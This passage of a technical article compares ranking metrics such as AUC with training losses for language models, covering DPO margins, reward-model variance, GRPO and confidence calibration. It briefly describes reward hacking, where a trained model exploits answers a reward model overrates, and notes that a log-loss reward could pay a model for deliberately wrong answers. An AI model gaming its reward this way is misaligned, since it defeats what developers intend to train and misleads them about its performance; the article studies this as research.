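The theorem also concerns the excess loss over the best model in the family, not the loss itself. Mohri and Zhong write in their abstract that minimising the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, but this is true only of the excess loss. Every misordered or tied pair has a DPO loss of at least 0.693, so the share of such pairs cannot exceed the mean loss divided by 0.693. For any model and any data, a mean loss of 0.1 therefore guarantees that at most about 14% of pairs are misordered or tied. At a mean loss of 0.6, the limit is 87%, which is nearly useless.

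The theorem assumes that the smallest score gap shrinks to zero and that, for any given pair, some model in the family can order it correctly. Strictly, these assumptions cannot both hold for language models with a finite vocabulary and prompts and answers of limited length. Such models have only a finite number of pairs to rank, so the smallest gap could shrink to zero only if some pair were tied under every model, and no model could then order that pair correctly. The gaps may still be small enough to make the guarantee very weak. For finite data, Mohri and Zhong prove that the guarantee returns if the labels never contradict one another and the network can order every pair correctly and enlarge its scores without limit.

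### Adding a margin

Their remedy is to subtract a margin, γ, from the difference in scores before computing the loss, so that a pair barely in the right order still has a substantial loss. With γ = 0.7, the push to separate a tied pair rises from 0.50 to 0.67. SimPO, an earlier method that drops the reference model, already uses a fixed margin. Mohri and Zhong argue that a fixed margin forces the model to score synonymous answers differently. Their version, SA-DPO, makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning between the two answers, as measured by a separate text-embedding model.

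Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5 7B on a smaller mixture of preference data, with five runs for each method. The table gives the share of test pairs ranked in the right order. "Distinct" pairs differ in meaning by more than the median, and "similar" pairs by less.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, similar | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
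| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Smaller mixture, distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Smaller mixture, similar | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO gains about two points over DPO, except on the most ambiguous pairs, where it gains 11. A separate judge model rated SA-DPO's answers above DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons on 200 prompts. With a sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be between 52% and 65%.

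The results support using a margin more strongly than they support Mohri and Zhong's explanation for it. In a test on 100 nearly identical pairs, SA-DPO reached a loss of 0.003 while DPO stopped at 0.17, which they take as evidence that SA-DPO requires less separation between synonyms. But subtracting a margin can only raise the loss at a given difference in scores, so SA-DPO must have reached its lower loss by separating the answers more. Their figures confirm this, with an average separation of about 6.3 for SA-DPO and 1.7 for DPO.

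### Why an accurate reward model can train a model poorly

In RLHF, a reward model ranks the answers. Developers usually judge it by accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. This measure matches the reward model's pairwise training loss much better than ranking accuracy matches DPO's loss. A new mismatch appears when developers use the rewards to train a language model, because that training depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order.

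In the simplest case, the language model has a separate adjustable score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities. Reinforcement learning then changes the score of an answer at a rate of

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward),

where the average is over the answers that the model currently writes. If all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, the rate is close to zero, even if their order is perfect. The table compares three sets of rewards for a prompt with three answers. The model writes A and B with a probability of 0.495 each and C with a probability of 0.01, and the true order is A, B, C.

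| Rewards | A | B | C | Pairs in the right order | Variance of rewards | Push on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Compressed | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Misordered | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The compressed rewards have perfect accuracy, but they mainly separate A from C, which the model rarely writes. The misordered rewards rank C above B, but they raise the probability of A fastest because they separate A and B, the two likely answers, more than the other rewards do.

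Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. To raise the average reward by a fixed amount, training needs time at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the rewards. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result holds for the true reward as well as for the reward used in training. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The variance also depends on which answers the language model tends to write, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

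To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with several reward models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of true human preferences. They varied how many of the training pairs came from Pythia's own answers and how many from UltraFeedback. They also compressed the true rewards without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale because multiplying every reward by ten would otherwise raise the variance a hundredfold.

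| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's answers only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True rewards | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True rewards, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed rewards raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation should not be taken as typical, because there were only a handful of reward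 models and one was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

High variance alone is not enough either. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and another model produced a larger gain in true reward. Accuracy matters more in long training because the true reward eventually levels off or falls when the language model finds answers that the reward model overrates, which is known as reward hacking. The theory explains the speed of early training, though some of its theorems cover only simplified models, and it does not explain the outcome of long training.

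### When order is enough, and which errors matter

Whether the size of the rewards matters depends on how developers use them. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards matters here, as with AUC, and Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

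The same reward models can therefore compare differently in the two uses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares an ordinary reward model with two variants, using a larger reward model as the standard of quality. All three did about equally well in best-of-N sampling on 500 prompts. When the reward models were used to train a language model with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the results with the two variants soon declined because of reward hacking.

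A likely reason is that training changes which answers the reward model has to score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that accuracy on held-out pairs is measured on the data set's answers, while the trained model moves towards answers that may be quite different. Such a difference can matter a lot even before training starts. Among reward models without perfect accuracy in Razin and colleagues' table, the one with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback answers had the lowest accuracy on Pythia's.

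Accuracy also treats every misordered pair as equally harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, argues that some errors do no harm and others help. An error about an answer that the language model almost never writes has little effect, because the answer's effect on the training update is multiplied by its probability. An answer whose reward is wrong but still below the current average reward usually loses probability anyway.

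The helpful errors involve mediocre answers. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the push is 0.014 on the best answer and 0.37 on the mediocre one. The model soon writes the mediocre answer almost every time, and then improves very slowly. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, the push on that answer becomes slightly negative and the push on the best answer rises to 0.020. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes exact gradients and answers that share no features. In practice, a model learns from sampled answers, and would see this best answer only about once in 100 attempts.

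They used these ideas to adjust the accuracy measure so that a misordered pair counts as an error only if the worse answer's reward is at least as high as the language model's current average. They then trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared both measures with the gain in true reward, again using ArmoRM's scores as the truth. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

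## Reasoning models trained on correct answers and judged by their confidence

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check whether an answer is right, so developers can train models directly on correctness, without a reward model. The reward then depends on whether answers are right or wrong, much as the error rate does. But users also need to know which answers to trust, and that depends on whether the model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Training can improve accuracy but worsen this ranking by confidence, which makes this the closest modern parallel to the AUC example.

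### How GRPO uses the reward

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight.
2. A checking program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The result is the answer's advantage.
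4. An update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, within a limit on the size of the change.

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect. The original algorithm also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that some later versions omit.

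The advantage does not depend on the model's confidence. A right answer with a very low probability gets the same advantage as one with a probability near 1.

### Abstaining and choosing among answers

Some errors will remain no matter how well a model is trained. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that the objectives used to train language models would lead to errors even if the training text contained none.

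One way to limit the harm is to abstain when confidence is below a threshold. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 correct. If it withholds the 50 answers with the lowest confidence, the remaining 50 are all correct if confidence ranks the answers perfectly, but only about 30 are correct if confidence carries no information. Another way is to generate several answers to each question and submit the one with the highest confidence.

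To abstain well, a model has to compare its confidence in answers to different questions, while to choose well it has to compare its confidence in answers to the same question. A model can do one well without doing the other well. Suppose its confidence is 0.9 in the right answer and 0.8 in the wrong answer to one question, and 0.4 in the right answer and 0.3 in the wrong answer to another. The AUC is 1 within each question but 0.75 over all four answers, because the wrong answer to the first question ranks above the right answer to the second.

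A reasoning model's accuracy does not limit either kind of AUC. A model that is right 60% of the time can have any AUC from 0 to 1, because accuracy here is the share of answers that are correct, which only sets the base rate of the ranking problem. For the classifiers in earlier sections, a fixed error rate narrowed the range of possible AUCs because the error rate and the AUC were computed from the same scores.

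### Accuracy up, AUC down

In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 mathematics problems. They measured confidence by perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of the average log-likelihood per token. Lower perplexity means higher confidence, and a perplexity of 1.25 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.8. They calculated the AUC within each question, using the model's right and wrong answers, and then averaged over questions.

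As GRPO training continued, accuracy rose but AUC fell. AUC also fell with GSPO, a related algorithm that likewise bases advantages on rewards alone. With the paper's own method, CAPO, which bases advantages on a pairwise logistic loss, AUC rose during training and accuracy matched or exceeded GRPO's.

The table shows the AUC on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for school students, and the accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 contests combined when confidence is used to help select the answer.

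| Model | AUC, GRPO | AUC, CAPO | Selected answers right, GRPO | Selected answers right, CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 20.3% | 25.3% |
| 7B | 0.54 | 0.79 | 33.3% | 38.3% |

At 0.54, the confidence of the 7B model barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

The gain in selected answers is weaker evidence than the gap in AUC. The two contests have 60 problems in total, so five percentage points is three problems. CAPO's individual answers were also the most accurate of any method on both contests, which would help however the answers were ranked. The selection rule is partly a vote, because it samples 16 answers, groups those with the same final result, and adds up the confidences in each group. Confidence here is one divided by perplexity. An answer with a perplexity of 1.05 counts as 0.95 of a vote and one with a perplexity of 2.5 counts as 0.40, so three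 doubtful answers that agree outvote one confident answer.

### GRPO as a loss on pairs

To explain the decline, Wang and colleagues rewrite GRPO's update as training on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The group with two right answers and six wrong ones has 12 such pairs. If each pair pushes its right answer up by 1 and its wrong answer down by 1, each right answer totals 6 because it is in six pairs, and each wrong answer totals −2 because it is in two. Dividing by the eight answers gives 0.75 and −0.25, the advantages GRPO uses.

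The linear pairwise loss is −t, where the margin t is the right answer's average log-likelihood per token minus the wrong answer's. Its slope is the same at every margin, so unlike hinge loss, it still trains the model to widen the margin after it passes 1.

Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is inconsistent for AUC. Their result seems to contradict one they quote from Gao and Zhou, which gives a sufficient condition for consistency. The line −t meets that condition because it is convex, differentiable and always decreasing.

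The gap in Gao and Zhou's proof is the assumption that some set of scores achieves the lowest possible risk. No such set exists for the linear loss. In the four-item example from the first section, the average margin is 1.75, so the risk is −1.75. Multiplying every score by 100 lowers the risk to −175 but leaves the AUC at 0.75. Wang and colleagues prove inconsistency by showing that the risk can fall without limit while the order stays wrong. The sufficient condition therefore needs an extra requirement that the risk has a minimum.

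### What the linear loss rewards when scores are bounded

Real training does not produce infinite scores, so it is more informative to ask which scores the linear loss favours within a fixed range, say from −1 to 1. With base rate π, and η as the probability that an item is positive, the average score is E[ηs]/π among the positives and E[(1 − η)s]/(1 − π) among the negatives, where E is the average over all items. Subtracting gives

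average margin = E[(η − π)s] / (π(1 − π)).

The numerator is the covariance between the label and the score. It is largest when each item with η above π gets a score of 1 and each item with η below π gets −1. The best score is therefore the sign of η − π, a classifier that has its threshold at the base rate and does not rank the items on either side of it.

The three equally common groups from earlier, with η of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, have a base rate of 0.567.

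| Scores of the three groups | Average margin | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1 | 0.996 | 0.749 |
| 1, 0.5, −1 | 0.973 | 0.817 |

The second row has the right order but a smaller average margin, so the linear loss is lower for the tie. Pointwise hinge loss had the same fault. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) derives a matching result for a linear loss on single items. When scores are bounded, the best score is the sign of 2η − 1, so the threshold is one half instead of the base rate.

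### Does this explain the fall in AUC?

The argument has a weak point when applied to GRPO. Once the model has written an answer, the answer is either right or wrong, so η is 0 or 1 for every item. The sign of η − π is then 1 for every right answer and −1 for every wrong one, which ranks them perfectly. Wang and colleagues cite a guarantee for their own loss that relies on the same noise-free setting. In that setting, the linear loss would also give the best AUC, provided that scores are bounded and the model can represent any function.

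The explanation therefore also requires that the network cannot fully separate right answers from wrong ones. If some right and wrong answers are indistinguishable to it, their scores have to move together, and the group behaves like an item with an η between 0 and 1. This assumption is plausible for hard mathematics problems, but the inconsistency proof does not establish it.

The pairwise form also holds only for one update at a time, with the sampled answers fixed. Over a whole run, GRPO maximises the share of right answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that GRPO overfits easy examples and lowers the perplexity of both right and wrong answers. A uniform drop would not change how the answers rank, so for AUC to fall, the model's confidence must rise more on wrong answers than on right ones.

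How strongly each loss pushes on each pair may matter more than consistency. In an earlier example, both positives started at 0.1 and both negatives at 0. The positives then moved to 3 and −0.1, and the negatives to 0 and −3. AUC fell from 1 to 0.75 while the average margin rose from 0.1 to 2.95. The pairwise logistic loss also improves, from 0.64 to 0.21, so it does not prevent the drop in AUC. But after the change, it puts a weight of 0.52 on the misordered pair and about 0.05 or less on each of the others, while the linear loss still weights all four pairs equally.

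With CAPO's settings for the 7B model, a right answer with a perplexity of 2.5 paired with a wrong answer at 1.05 gets a weight of 0.85. If the perplexities are swapped, the weight is 0.15. GRPO treats both pairs alike.

CAPO also filters the training answers. It ignores right answers with a perplexity above 2.5 under the starting model, treating them as probable lucky guesses, and wrong answers with a perplexity below 1.05, treating them as probably close to correct. Without this filter, accuracy stalled early or declined. Adding the filter to GRPO did not raise AUC, which suggests that the new loss is responsible for the improvement in AUC. Oddly, the filter discards some of the most badly ordered answers, on which the pairwise loss would otherwise act most strongly.

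### When the answers change during training

Each reasoning model ranks its own answers by confidence, whereas in the classic AUC example two models score the same items. Training a reasoning model therefore changes the answers being ranked as well as their scores, and the change in answers alone can lower the AUC.

| | Confidence of right answers | Confidence of wrong answers | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
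| Before | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 | 40% | 0.83 |
| After | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.50 |

Training has replaced the two least confident errors with right answers and left one confident error. The model is strictly more useful, and its confidence in any particular answer hasn't changed, but the errors that were easy to spot by their low confidence are gone. Training also changes which questions count toward the ranking metric, because a question whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong has no pairs to rank.

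This effect may account for part of the fall during GRPO training. It is less likely to explain the gap between GRPO and CAPO, since their accuracies were similar. Scoring one fixed set of answers with the model before and after training would separate a change in ranking from a change in errors.

Wang and colleagues also measured confidence only by perplexity, and CAPO trains on the same quantity that the evaluation ranks by. Both models are small, and all six tests are in mathematics.

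### Predicting random outcomes

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) avoided the problem of changing answers by training models to predict the probability of outcomes that are partly random. In a simulation, they divided 10,000 yes-or-no questions into 20 categories, each with its own probability of "yes", drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

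The model trained with standard GRPO ended up predicting 1% for every category with a true probability below one half and 99% for every category above it. As in the fixed-error example, its AUC was lower (0.75 instead of 0.82) even though its accuracy was 75%, the same as with the other algorithms. The formulas from earlier sections give almost the same AUCs. When η is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best AUC is 0.83, and a classifier with only two scores reaches 0.75.

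They traced the fault to dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and the model tries two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. The reward for 0.9 is 0.25 higher than the reward for 0.7 if the outcome is "yes", and 1.10 lower if it is "no". On average it is 0.15 lower, which correctly favours 0.7. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns every advantage into 1 or −1, however large the difference in reward. The prediction of 0.9 then gets an advantage of 1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the other 30%, so training favours it.

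Leaving out the division restored the AUC to 0.82. The pattern also appeared when Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. AUC was 0.69 with the division and 0.72 without it, and accuracy was 67% and 68%, respectively.

Wang and colleagues had already left out the division and their AUC still fell, so the two declines need different explanations. The rewards also differed, since Bereket and Leskovec rewarded the stated probability itself and Wang and colleagues rewarded only correctness.

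### Other tests of training on correctness alone

Three other groups measured AUC before and after training on correctness, mostly using the confidence that a model states in words or numbers when asked. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and programming. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and also tested it on other subjects.

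| Study and test | Measure of confidence | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | stated | 39.7% to 63.0% | 0.54 to 0.50 |
| Same, mathematics | stated | 56.1% to 72.9% | 0.56 to 0.47 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | stated | 46.4% to 57.4% | 0.61 to 0.53 |
| Same, mathematics | probability of the text | 49.0% to 60.4% | 0.78 to 0.75 |
| Same, programming | not specified | 44.2% to 51.4% | 0.70 to 0.77 |
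| Shuoyuan Wang and colleagues, mathematics | stated | 59.3% to 64.2% | 0.72 to 0.73 |
| Same, other subjects | stated | 45.4% to 43.9% | 0.66 to 0.64 |

(Ma and colleagues give the starting average for the probability of the text as 0.796, but their figures for the five tests average 0.776.)

AUC fell in most of these comparisons, but in programming it rose on all three tests. Ma's group and Shuoyuan Wang's group started from the same model and took mathematics problems from the same source, yet stated confidence got clearly worse in one study and slightly better in the other. So the decline is common, but it depends on the task and on details of training and prompting.

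The result also depends on how confidence is measured. Damani and colleagues found that the stated confidence of the model trained on HotpotQA was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.50. The average probability of the tokens in the same model's answers had an AUC of 0.72, so the model still had information about which answers were right that its stated confidence did not reflect. In mathematics, the average token probability had an AUC of only 0.52.

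### Rewarding accurate confidence

With a reward of 1 or 0, a wild guess with a 10% chance of success earns 0.1 on average, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Damani and colleagues therefore asked the model to state a confidence q along with its answer and changed the reward to

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p². A better answer always earns more, so the model gains nothing by giving up accuracy for easier predictions.

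If log loss replaced the Brier score, a model could earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer than by giving its best one. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would earn 0.

On HotpotQA, the new reward raised the AUC of stated confidence from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. In mathematics, AUC rose from 0.47 to 0.67 and accuracy was almost unchanged. When the model sampled several answers to a question, weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence gave higher average accuracy across seven test sets than a plain majority vote.

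Shuoyuan Wang and colleagues found that this approach is limited because models rarely state low confidence. Fewer than 5% of responses from three models had a stated confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning has little effect on outputs that a model rarely produces, so a model that almost never gives a confidence of 20% learns very slowly to do so. Wang's group first fine-tuned the model on examples with evenly spread confidence values, then applied the reward used by Damani and colleagues. This raised AUC from 0.82 to 0.86 in mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 in other subjects. Fine-tuning alone improved the ranking in mathematics but lowered AUC in other subjects from 0.66 to 0.61.

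The evidence is mixed on whether the combined reward lowers accuracy. On AIME 2024, Ma and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy from 40.0% to 32.8%. Rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately gave an accuracy of 41.6% and raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.91. Shuoyuan Wang and colleagues found no such drop in mathematics, where accuracy was 65.3% with the combined reward and 64.2% with the correctness reward.

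Higher accuracy by itself narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its results. Ma and colleagues argue that raising such a model's accuracy inevitably conflicts with reducing its calibration error, but their derivation treats accuracy as fixed when calculating the change in calibration error. In their mathematics tests, GRPO cut the average calibration error of stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.372, although its AUC fell.

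### Measurements on larger models

The training experiments all used models with at most eight billion parameters. Outsiders can usually test larger commercial models only after training is finished. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. The models gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each answer.

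Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUC, at 0.81. Several models came close, including OpenAI's two open-weight models at 0.79 and 0.80. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.77, and GPT-5.4 only 0.65. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced the leaders. The prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not apply to long worked solutions.

In a small medical test, AUC also did not rise steadily with capability. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano had the same accuracy, 94.4%, but AUCs of 0.92 and 0.87. GPT-4.1-mini was more accurate, at 96.3%, but had an AUC of only 0.79. Each model made only four to six errors on the 108 questions, so the differences in AUC could easily be chance.

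Cacioli also compared successive models on the same questions. AUC rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. On the rest, its average confidence was only 2.7 points lower than the older model's. Most of the improvement in AUC therefore came from correcting confident errors.

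Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.80 for a different reason. The newer model had become better at recognising answers likely to be wrong. It corrected only 35% of the confident errors, but its confidence on the remaining ones fell by 7.9 points.
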